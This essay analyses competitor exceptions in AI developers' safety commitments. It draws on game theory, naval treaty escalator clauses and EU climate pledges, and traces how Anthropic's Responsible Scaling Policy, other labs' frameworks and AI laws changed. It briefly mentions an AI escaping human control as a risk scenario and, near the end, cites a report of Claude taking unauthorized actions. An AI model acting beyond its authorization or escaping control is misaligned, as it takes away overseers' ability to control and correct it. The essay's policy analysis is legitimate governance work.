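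In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that called for an international framework to pace development and said "intense competitive pressure" stops any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But a developer that thinks the race could kill its own staff and customers may prefer to stay slow as long as its rivals do. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A competitor exception suits it well because each side can promise restraint without fear that the other will exploit it, provided each can see what the other is doing.

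Contract law would be wary of such a trigger, since competition is as foreseeable as a change in price.

### Whether a rival's lapse makes one's own harmless

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful examination of the argument that restraint achieves little. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, published the brief. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk relative to rivals' models. The brief remarks that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

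A developer that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival's model has to show that the model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own to match would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Developers struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model required them. A developer may learn about a rival's model from press releases and published test results, which can exaggerate its capabilities or use different methods. Safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and different techniques can protect equally well. Motivated reasoning would lead a developer to overrate a rival's model or underrate the rival's safeguards, and after either mistake it would conclude that it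 may relax its own commitments.

Even a developer that knew everything about its rival could raise the total risk by copying its actions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must all hold for the total to stay the same: bad actors know about the rival's unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together.

Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 60 of them know about the rival's model and can use it. The other 40 know only the developer's more famous model. If the developer drops its safeguards, the number who can get help rises from 60 to 100, even though the two models are equally capable. The first 60 may also get better help if one model is good at planning and the other at writing code.

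The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, and a rival's equally bad chatbot doesn't make them safer. If the rival has 10 million users and the developer has 90 million, matching the rival's standard raises the number of people exposed from 10 million to 100 million.

When any one system could cause a disaster, such as an AI escaping human control, each unsafe developer adds to the risk. If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing the disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98⁵), rising to about 40 percent over five years. The fifth developer to drop its safeguards adds 1.8 percentage points to the yearly figure, almost as much as the first, even though each of the five can truthfully say that most of the risk comes from the others.

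The risks may not be independent. If all five systems share a hidden flaw that would make them fail together, the total risk could be as low as 2 percent, and the fifth developer might add none. Developers use similar methods, so the true figure is probably between 2 percent and the total calculated for independent risks. Several escaped systems could also make each other more dangerous, which the calculation leaves out.

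The same numbers can support the argument about losing the lead. Suppose the fifth developer cuts its own chance of disaster to 0.5 percent by keeping its safeguards, which lowers the total from 9.6 percent to 8.2 percent. If the other four respond to its slower progress by taking more risks, and the chance of disaster for each rises from 2 percent to 2.4 percent, the benefit disappears. The benefit grows if its example instead makes them slightly more careful. Much of the disagreement about competitor exceptions is about which reaction is more likely, and nobody has good measurements of either.

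A developer may still feel that it can't be responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues respond with a hypothetical case in which a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all five operators liable.

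Standards can fall quickly or slowly under such exceptions. One careless developer can cause a rapid decline if all the others are allowed to match it. The decline can also be gradual, with each developer accepting slightly more risk than its rivals already do. If ten successive releases each add 10 percent to the level of risk before them, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high, though no single increase looked large. Measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, would expose the slow decline, but it wouldn't settle how a developer should respond to a reckless rival.

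### False alarms

An exception triggered by a competitor's action can end a commitment that everyone has kept, because a firm may wrongly conclude that its competitor has broken it. Suppose two firms each promise to maintain a safeguard unless the other drops it, and both maintain it. Each checks on the other once a month, and each check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly indicating a breach. Over the 24 checks in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent. If a firm may act only when a second, independent check with the same error rate agrees, the chance of a mistaken invocation falls to about 6 percent.

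The table also includes a case in which the second check repeats half of the first check's mistakes, and a group of five firms that all watch one another.

| Evidence a firm needs | Chance of a mistaken invocation in a year, two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 71% | almost 100% |
| Two checks that share half their mistakes | 46% | 99.8% |
| Two independent checks | 6% | 45% |

Independent checks are hard to arrange, since two analysts may well rely on the same leaked memo or boastful press release. The number of firms matters even more, because five firms make 240 checks a year, and a standard of evidence that works for two rivals could fail for an industry.

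A firm that invokes the exception by mistake also triggers it for its competitor. Once the first firm has dropped its safeguard, the competitor may drop its own, and neither has broken its promise. A firm that expects this may prepare to drop its safeguard early, much as workers who expect a devaluation can help to cause one.

Requiring a second check makes real breaches harder to detect. If each check catches a real breach 80 percent of the time, both will catch it only 64 percent of the time. If the breach continues, repeating the checks the next month raises the chance of having caught it to 87 percent. The extra delay is acceptable unless a month's head start is decisive.

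Another way to reduce false alarms is to tell the suspected rival before acting and give it a chance to explain.

### The naval escalator clauses

The London naval treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy didn't accept those limits. The treaty therefore contained what became known as an escalator clause. If one of the three thought that new ships built by a country not bound by these limits materially affected its security, it could enlarge its own fleet. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

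Letting each country match another's percentage increase kept the three fleets in balance, but it could multiply a small increase. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 150,000 tons of destroyers each, and Japan 105,500. If Britain added 10 percent, or 15,000 tons, in response to French building, the other two could also add 10 percent, bringing the total increase to 40,550 tons.

In January 1936, Japan left the talks on a successor treaty. Britain, France and the United States signed the new treaty without Japan that March. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* capped battleships at 35,000 tons. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage (Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*).

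The limit on battleship guns had an automatic exception. The maximum was 14 inches, but it would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the 1922 Washington naval treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the maximum rose without anyone having to judge Japan's intentions.

The exception for ship size required more judgment. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the treaty's limits, a party could exceed them too, but only as far as it considered necessary for its security. It had to tell the other parties exactly how it would exceed the limits and why, consult them on how to keep the departure small, and wait three months. A separate clause let parties change their yearly building plans when circumstances changed, but another party's construction within the limits did not count as such a change.

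Early in 1938, after reports that Japan was building bigger battleships, the three governments asked it to confirm that it would stay within 35,000 tons. When Japan refused to disclose its plans, the three governments treated the refusal as grounds for using the exception and agreed that June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, the treaty had no automatic provision for raising the size limit, so the change required diplomacy.

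They had guessed correctly. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced over 60,000 tons, far above even the new limit.

The escalator clause kept the treaty in force among its members. They still shared a limit on battleship size, and had to announce each year's programme and give four months' notice of a ship's details before starting to build it. Britain designed its next class at about 40,500 tons, well under the new maximum. But the clause did not restrain Japan. The treaty also set no overall limit on the number of ships, and in May 1938 the United States authorised a 20 percent increase in its navy. War began in Europe the next year, so how long the new limit would have lasted in peacetime is unknown.

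A battleship takes years to build, so the naval powers could tolerate three months of notice. An AI developer could lose much of its lead in that time and would probably insist on a shorter wait. The naval powers also replaced one number with another, which is easier to copy. A developer could specify the lower standard it would move to, instead of reserving a right to lower its standard by an unstated amount.

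### Promises that rise when others join

A party can also make its promise stricter if others join. In 2007 the European Union's leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever anyone else did. They offered to increase the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries accepted comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

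On paper, "20 percent, or 30 if others act" requires the same cuts as "30 percent, or 20 if others don't". Under either wording, a government that judges its own case could settle for 20 percent by deciding that others have done too little. But the two wordings differ in how a mistaken judgment affects everyone else. If the EU wrongly concluded that others were not doing their share, it would stay at 20 percent and its partners would have no new reason to do less. If a developer wrongly concludes that a rival has cut corners and does the same, it may trigger its rivals' exceptions.

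The EU's offer also included a minimum target that applied whatever other countries did, and it gave them something in return for joining, but this didn't persuade them. After the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the EU considered its condition unmet and kept the 20 percent target. By 2019 its emissions were about a quarter below their 1990 level, so the unconditional target was probably too low. A party making such an offer can look generous while promising only what it expected to do anyway.

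An AI developer could promise to complete its safety tests in every case, and to add a three-month delay before release if its two main rivals did the same. This would suit a developer that wants a general slowdown, but not one that thinks even its basic tests will make it lose the lead.

### The dispute over pausing first

In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued over what a careful company should do while its rivals are still racing. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", in *Against SURA*. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, which says that companies and countries worried about AI must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

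Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause (Plan A) but thinks it probably won't happen. In his fallback, Plan C, the companies that take the danger seriously build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and work on making one system safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. He argues that telling the careful companies to stop now would ruin this plan.

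Plan C has a built-in competitor exception, because the pause ends when a rival gets close. The least careful company therefore determines how long the others have for safety work. The others must estimate its progress from outside, and if they overestimate it, they release too early.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C differs mostly in tone from openly racing for dominance. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly on that test because any company can consider itself the careful one.

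In a later reply, Alexander said he had never opposed bargaining, only the idea that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He compared such a surrender to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the reply and changes the comparison so that firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone on Earth, and a third country starts stockpiling them to stop a second country from seizing power.

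The right comparison depends on where the danger comes from. A nuclear arsenal can protect its owner by deterring an attack. If the main danger of advanced AI is that an enemy will use it, a careful company's system might offer similar protection. If the main danger is that developers will lose control of their own systems, another system adds to the risk, as in the example of the five developers. Someone can reasonably hold either view or fear both dangers.

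Mowshowitz accepts that a worldwide pause may fail and that a fallback matters, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks Alexander treats the two plans as more opposed than they are. Many actions that make a worldwide pause more likely would also help the fallback. He expects that reasonable calls to stop would help both on balance, though he isn't sure. He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who continues to build something that might kill everyone.

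In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, an AI researcher who has worked at several AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute, says that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal. Irving suggests that one leading company stop its research on making models more capable and move the staff to safety work and products. The company would define the pause itself, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. If the other companies didn't follow, it would resume training.

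This limits what the company can lose. Suppose a two-month pause has a 10 percent chance of starting a general one, and otherwise the company loses two months of its lead. The pause is worthwhile if a general pause is worth more than nine times as much as those two months. If the chance is 1 percent, a general pause must be worth more than 99 times as much. Alexander and Irving could agree on this logic and still disagree about the plan, because they may have very different odds in mind.

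A company could instead promise to pause only if its rivals do, which seems less risky. Irving denies that companies would find this strictly easier to accept, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how their rivals will behave, which he says companies don't tend to do. In 1938 three governments did act on Japan's silence, but doing so allowed them to build bigger battleships. A company is much less certain to halt a profitable project on such thin evidence.

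Irving's plan has the same problem, since the company must eventually decide whether the others have followed. A rival might stop its largest training runs but keep improving its algorithms. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that such research is harder to monitor than large-scale computing. A company that is falling behind will be inclined to decide that nobody has followed. It could limit this bias by announcing in advance how long it will wait and what would count as following, such as an outside inspection of the rivals' data centres. Mistakenly resuming would also do less damage than mistakenly dropping a long-standing safeguard, because the company would only be returning to what it did before the pause.

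A company can also make a unilateral promise so small that it needs no exception. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer grossly inadequate. He assumes six generations of models for illustration, over which the waits would add up to 84 days.

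## The exceptions in AI developers' safety commitments and in AI law

A 14-day wait is a small enough burden to promise without an exception. Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers much more burdensome measures, and its first version, in September 2023, already had an exception for what other developers might do. Anthropic has since rewritten the exception twice, and the second time it also removed the promise the exception applied to.

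### From rogue states to ordinary rivals

Under the if-then commitments in its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its safeguards weren't ready for a more capable model. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe. If AI could help prevent the catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially. It would consult governments and publish its reasons as far as it could.

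An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have been enough to trigger the exception. But Anthropic kept the decision for itself, because it would consult a government without needing its consent, and it set no limit on how long the exception could last.

A footnote in Version 2, released in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would also acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate them. Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment had suggested a similar exception a month before Version 2.

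The justification for loosening the restrictions had also changed. In 2023, it was that a more powerful model might help avert a disaster. In 2024, it was only that Anthropic's own model would add little risk, whether or not it helped anyone. That argument can fail if, for instance, criminals gain from combining two models. The conditions also required little of Anthropic. It had to promise to lobby for regulation that would bind its rivals, which a company already wants if it fears being the only careful one.

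### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause by amending the policy rather than invoking the footnote. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so by its own account it gave up the promise before the harm it feared had occurred.

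In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. The capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, but uncertain findings did little to persuade governments or rivals to act.

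Some of the safeguards for future models also looked impossible for a single company to achieve alone. The post cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which said that protecting a model's weights from top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but rejected the idea because it would undermine the policy's intent. Dropping the promise openly was more honest. But the company could also have kept the promise and used its exception later, which would have required showing that a particular rival had reached a particular threshold without equivalent safeguards. Because it amended the policy instead, it did not have to show this.

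Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, for models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to share warnings with policymakers. It recommends that the industry adopt protections that even such a team could not reliably get around, with security one step below the level that RAND called impossible. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

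Anthropic publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades itself on them. It also publishes Risk Reports describing the safeguards in use, and promises either to keep to those descriptions or to report noteworthy departures, usually in the next Risk Report. It should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. That standard doesn't cover temporary changes, and the policy doesn't define "temporary". An ordinary escape clause applies only under specified conditions, but Anthropic can depart from its Risk Reports for any reason as long as it later discloses the departure.

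### The appendix on competitors

Version 3 also added an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, it covers these situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and is well ahead | No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
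| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic would count a model as "highly capable" if it could automate AI research by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress has become twice as fast, automation may well be largely responsible, and further acceleration seems likely. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, so if AI systems normally gain the equivalent of nine times as much computing power in a year, they would have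 to gain 81 times as much. The promises to delay therefore don't cover a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon but can't do the company's research, although Anthropic separately plans to keep its current protections against that danger.

Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has a close rival that is careless, which may well be the usual case. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). When the gap is this small, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up.

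The promise to match careful competitors becomes harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being careful. All four are careful 41 percent of the time. If Anthropic can get strong evidence about a careful rival only 70 percent of the time, the chance that all four are careful and Anthropic has strong evidence of it is less than 10 percent.

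The appendix also reverses the default when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. Under version 2, it had to keep its safeguards unless it found that a rival lacked them. Under version 3, it has to delay only if it finds that its rivals are careful, or that it has no close rivals. Suppose Anthropic has close rivals, they are careless half the time, and the evidence settles the question in 40 percent of cases. The older rule then binds Anthropic 80 percent of the time and the newer one 20 percent. With perfect information, both would bind it half the time. Since developers know little about each other's safeguards, most of the practical difference comes from this change in the default.

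The appendix gives competitors an incentive to publish good evidence of their safeguards, because doing so helps bind Anthropic to match them. Anthropic hopes this will help prevent an accidental race to the bottom. But if even one competitor near the front of the field is careless, the others lose that incentive.

Anthropic can always be more careful than the appendix requires, a point it clarified in version 3.1. It also writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that doesn't commit it to pause.

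### Who approves a decision based on marginal risk

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

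The Trust's approval is a meaningful check because the trustees have no financial stake in the company, although a large enough stockholder majority can overrule them. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and bases its decision even partly on marginal risk, it must also disclose how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This last requirement resembles the conditions in the 2024 footnote.

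The word "major" is the weak point, because the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role or a minor one. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the officer and the chief executive can probably decide whether their own decision needs anyone else's approval. An executive who wants to release a model could sincerely believe that its benefits were the main reason for the release and the rivals' behaviour a secondary one. Requiring the Trust's approval whenever a report mentions marginal risk would remove that judgment.

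The Trust approves Risk Reports, but Anthropic can release models between reports. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't clearly require the Trust to approve that analysis.

Outside review is required in even fewer cases. Anthropic must obtain it only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their findings, including any criticism of the company's conduct, but cannot veto the decision. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the decision could come before they finish. Anthropic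 plans to work towards finishing the review first.

### Rewriting the policy instead of using the exception

Under Anthropic's policy, the board and the Trust must both approve any decision that rests mainly on marginal risk. But to change the policy itself, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic could therefore remove the requirement for the Trust's approval without the Trust's consent. It must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand.

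Amendment is therefore effectively an override provision. It requires no particular event, the change need not expire, and the company is again in compliance with its policy once the text is amended. The Trust has some leverage because it elects most of the board. A director who voted to exclude the trustees would need their support for another term.

Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Most of the changes were small, and several made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Trust its powers over external review. Frequent revision is reasonable because safety tests can become obsolete within months. The company keeps a public changelog, which makes its amendments far easier to trace than most corporate policy changes.

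Some amendments, however, came at convenient moments. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the next security standard in version 2.2 so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said the main danger from such a model came from large numbers of people tricking it into helping them, and that the few employees able to steal it hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but the company made this judgment just before it had to meet the standard, when it had most to gain from lowering it.

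An earlier amendment followed a breach. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had completed one set of safety evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months. It had also failed to design some tests with the safety margin that the policy called for, and the new version made that margin less specific. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic argued that the old deadline had encouraged rushed work. A party can have good reasons to loosen a rule after breaking it, but the rule then has little influence on its next decision.

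Changing a definition can also change when an obligation starts. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold for automated research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that overall progress had to double. Version 3.4 covered the case where AI speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. If human researchers alone would have achieved only half as much as before and AI makes up the difference, overall progress is constant, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The company explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not a constant rate of progress. Still, both clarifications ruled out readings under which its obligations would have started earlier.

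In 2025 TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported the worry that AI companies would abandon their safety policies when those policies mattered most, though it noted that Anthropic had so far kept to its own. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company had predicted in February 2024 that voluntary governance would work until companies came close to human-level AI and competition overrode it. Two years after that prediction, Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the promise to pause.

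Anthropic's policy was not legally binding, since the company could rewrite it, and some critics argue that it was therefore never binding. But the policy did affect what Anthropic did. Anthropic credits it with making the company build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company applied the stricter safeguards in 2025 without proof that the policy required them. A public promise is harder to abandon because employees and journalists will notice, but it can still be abandoned. Anthropic says that it met the 2025 standard at reasonable cost and that later standards might be impossible for one company to meet. It kept the promise while doing so was affordable and removed it when keeping it looked likely to become very expensive. It is hard to know whether the later standards really were impossible to meet, because Anthropic never finished defining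 them.

### Other developers' exceptions

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

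These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which set no lower limit on safeguards. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's is easy to satisfy if the rival has almost none, so most of the protection has to come from the condition on overall risk. It is difficult to judge whether that condition is met. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI's management decides, with advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse the decision.

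Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has a broader exception. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying that they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. Google's own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The framework doesn't specify how many developers would have to lack similar protocols before Google dropped a safeguard, or which safeguards it would drop. If any gap in adoption across the field were enough, Google could nearly always use the exception.

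The thresholds in Meta's framework, also of February 2025, rest on the same reasoning. Meta would stop developing a model at the highest risk level, which a model reaches if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If someone could already cause that catastrophe with a rival's model, Meta's model may not enable it uniquely, in which case the commitment to stop doesn't apply and Meta needs no exception. Someone looking only for escape clauses will miss this, and Meta doesn't have to announce that a rival's model affected the result.

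| Policy | What has to happen | What the developer may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor makes catastrophe imminent, and AI could help to stop it | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
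| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's dangerous system lacks comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Leave some protocols unadopted | Nothing specific |
| Meta, February 2025 | People can already cause the catastrophe without Meta's model | Treat the model as below the highest threshold | Nothing specific |

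If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause, each could lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful developer, provided it judged that the overall risk would barely change. Outsiders could at least see this happening, because the clause requires an announcement. Under Google's and Meta's wording, they might have to infer the change from the models themselves.

Loose wording elsewhere in a framework can make an exception unnecessary. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have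 scored only 52 percent.

SaferAI found that almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, and that they generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. METR's survey found that eight of twelve policies set conditions for halting development. The two results are compatible because METR counted policies that had any such condition, while SaferAI assessed how definite the conditions were. A company that promises to pause if risks become "unacceptable" can avoid pausing by deciding that they are acceptable. A vague framework makes a broken promise very hard to identify, but it doesn't prove that a company behaves recklessly, and SaferAI's scores depend on its choice of criteria.

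### What the law allows

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the developer still writes the promise. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change doesn't need the state's approval, and the statute sets no standard for the justification.

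The law punishes a company for violating its framework but lets it amend the framework in advance. A company that ignores its own testing requirement risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it first deletes the requirement and explains why, it may owe no penalty, as long as the framework still contains everything the statute requires. The duty to explain still gives employees, journalists and legislators a dated document to compare with the company's conduct, and a developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance breaks the law.

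A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not violate the legal duty to follow the compliance framework. This separation probably makes companies more willing to publish ambitious goals, but readers have to check which document a promise is in.

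New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their frameworks and any material changes. Neither law has an exception for competition, and one is hardly necessary because a developer can change its framework to respond to a rival.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must give the European AI Office their full framework, and every update, within five business days of confirming it. They also record what changed and why. The office sees changes sooner than the public would under California's rule, and without redactions. A developer normally has to deliver its safety report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market, but an exception allows up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and immediately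 supplies an interim report.

Article 46 of the AI Act contains a much fuller escape clause. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank emergency calls, and not to general-purpose models as such. A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone may sell or use it. A national authority can allow a particular system onto the market before that assessment is complete for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets.

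Suppose floods overwhelm a country's emergency lines while a company's AI system for ranking calls is halfway through its assessment under the EU AI Act. To put the system into use before the assessment is finished, the company must ask the national authority for permission and justify the request. The authority may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exception postpones the procedure without waiving the safety standards. Permission lasts for a limited period while the company completes the assessment. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified.

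In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may even start using a system without permission, provided they request it during or after the use without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. A similar rule covers live facial recognition in public places, which the Act allows police to use only for a few purposes. In an emergency they can begin without the usual approval from a judge or independent body, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if they don't get it. Having to discard the results removes some of the benefit of invoking the exception without good reason, as it does for emergency wiretaps under American surveillance law.

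Article 46 has almost everything the companies' clauses lack: a decision-maker other than the developer, a limited duration, a second review and a way to return to the ordinary rule. This was possible because a regulator already existed to make the decisions. In the United States, much of the recent federal effort has been to encourage rather than require. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's hosting of outside evaluators.

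### Anthropic's release pause

The same essay, published on 30 November 2026, disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that these classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models, and it had pushed back some launches.

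Johnson's article and some headlines conflated this with a separate delay. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows human intentions and values. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company will extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The six weeks therefore don't indicate when general releases will resume. In another case, Anthropic limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

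*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) likewise describes a pause on general release. That wording would still allow Anthropic to give a new model to selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had been doing this by September.

To end the pause, the classifiers have to reach "the standard that we believe more capable models require", but how much they must improve is unclear. Anthropic judges both what the standard is and whether it has met it, and Johnson's account mentions no outside body that must agree. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on deployment. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with access similar to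 an employee's, so they may be able to see whether the classifiers have improved, but that access alone doesn't give them a vote.

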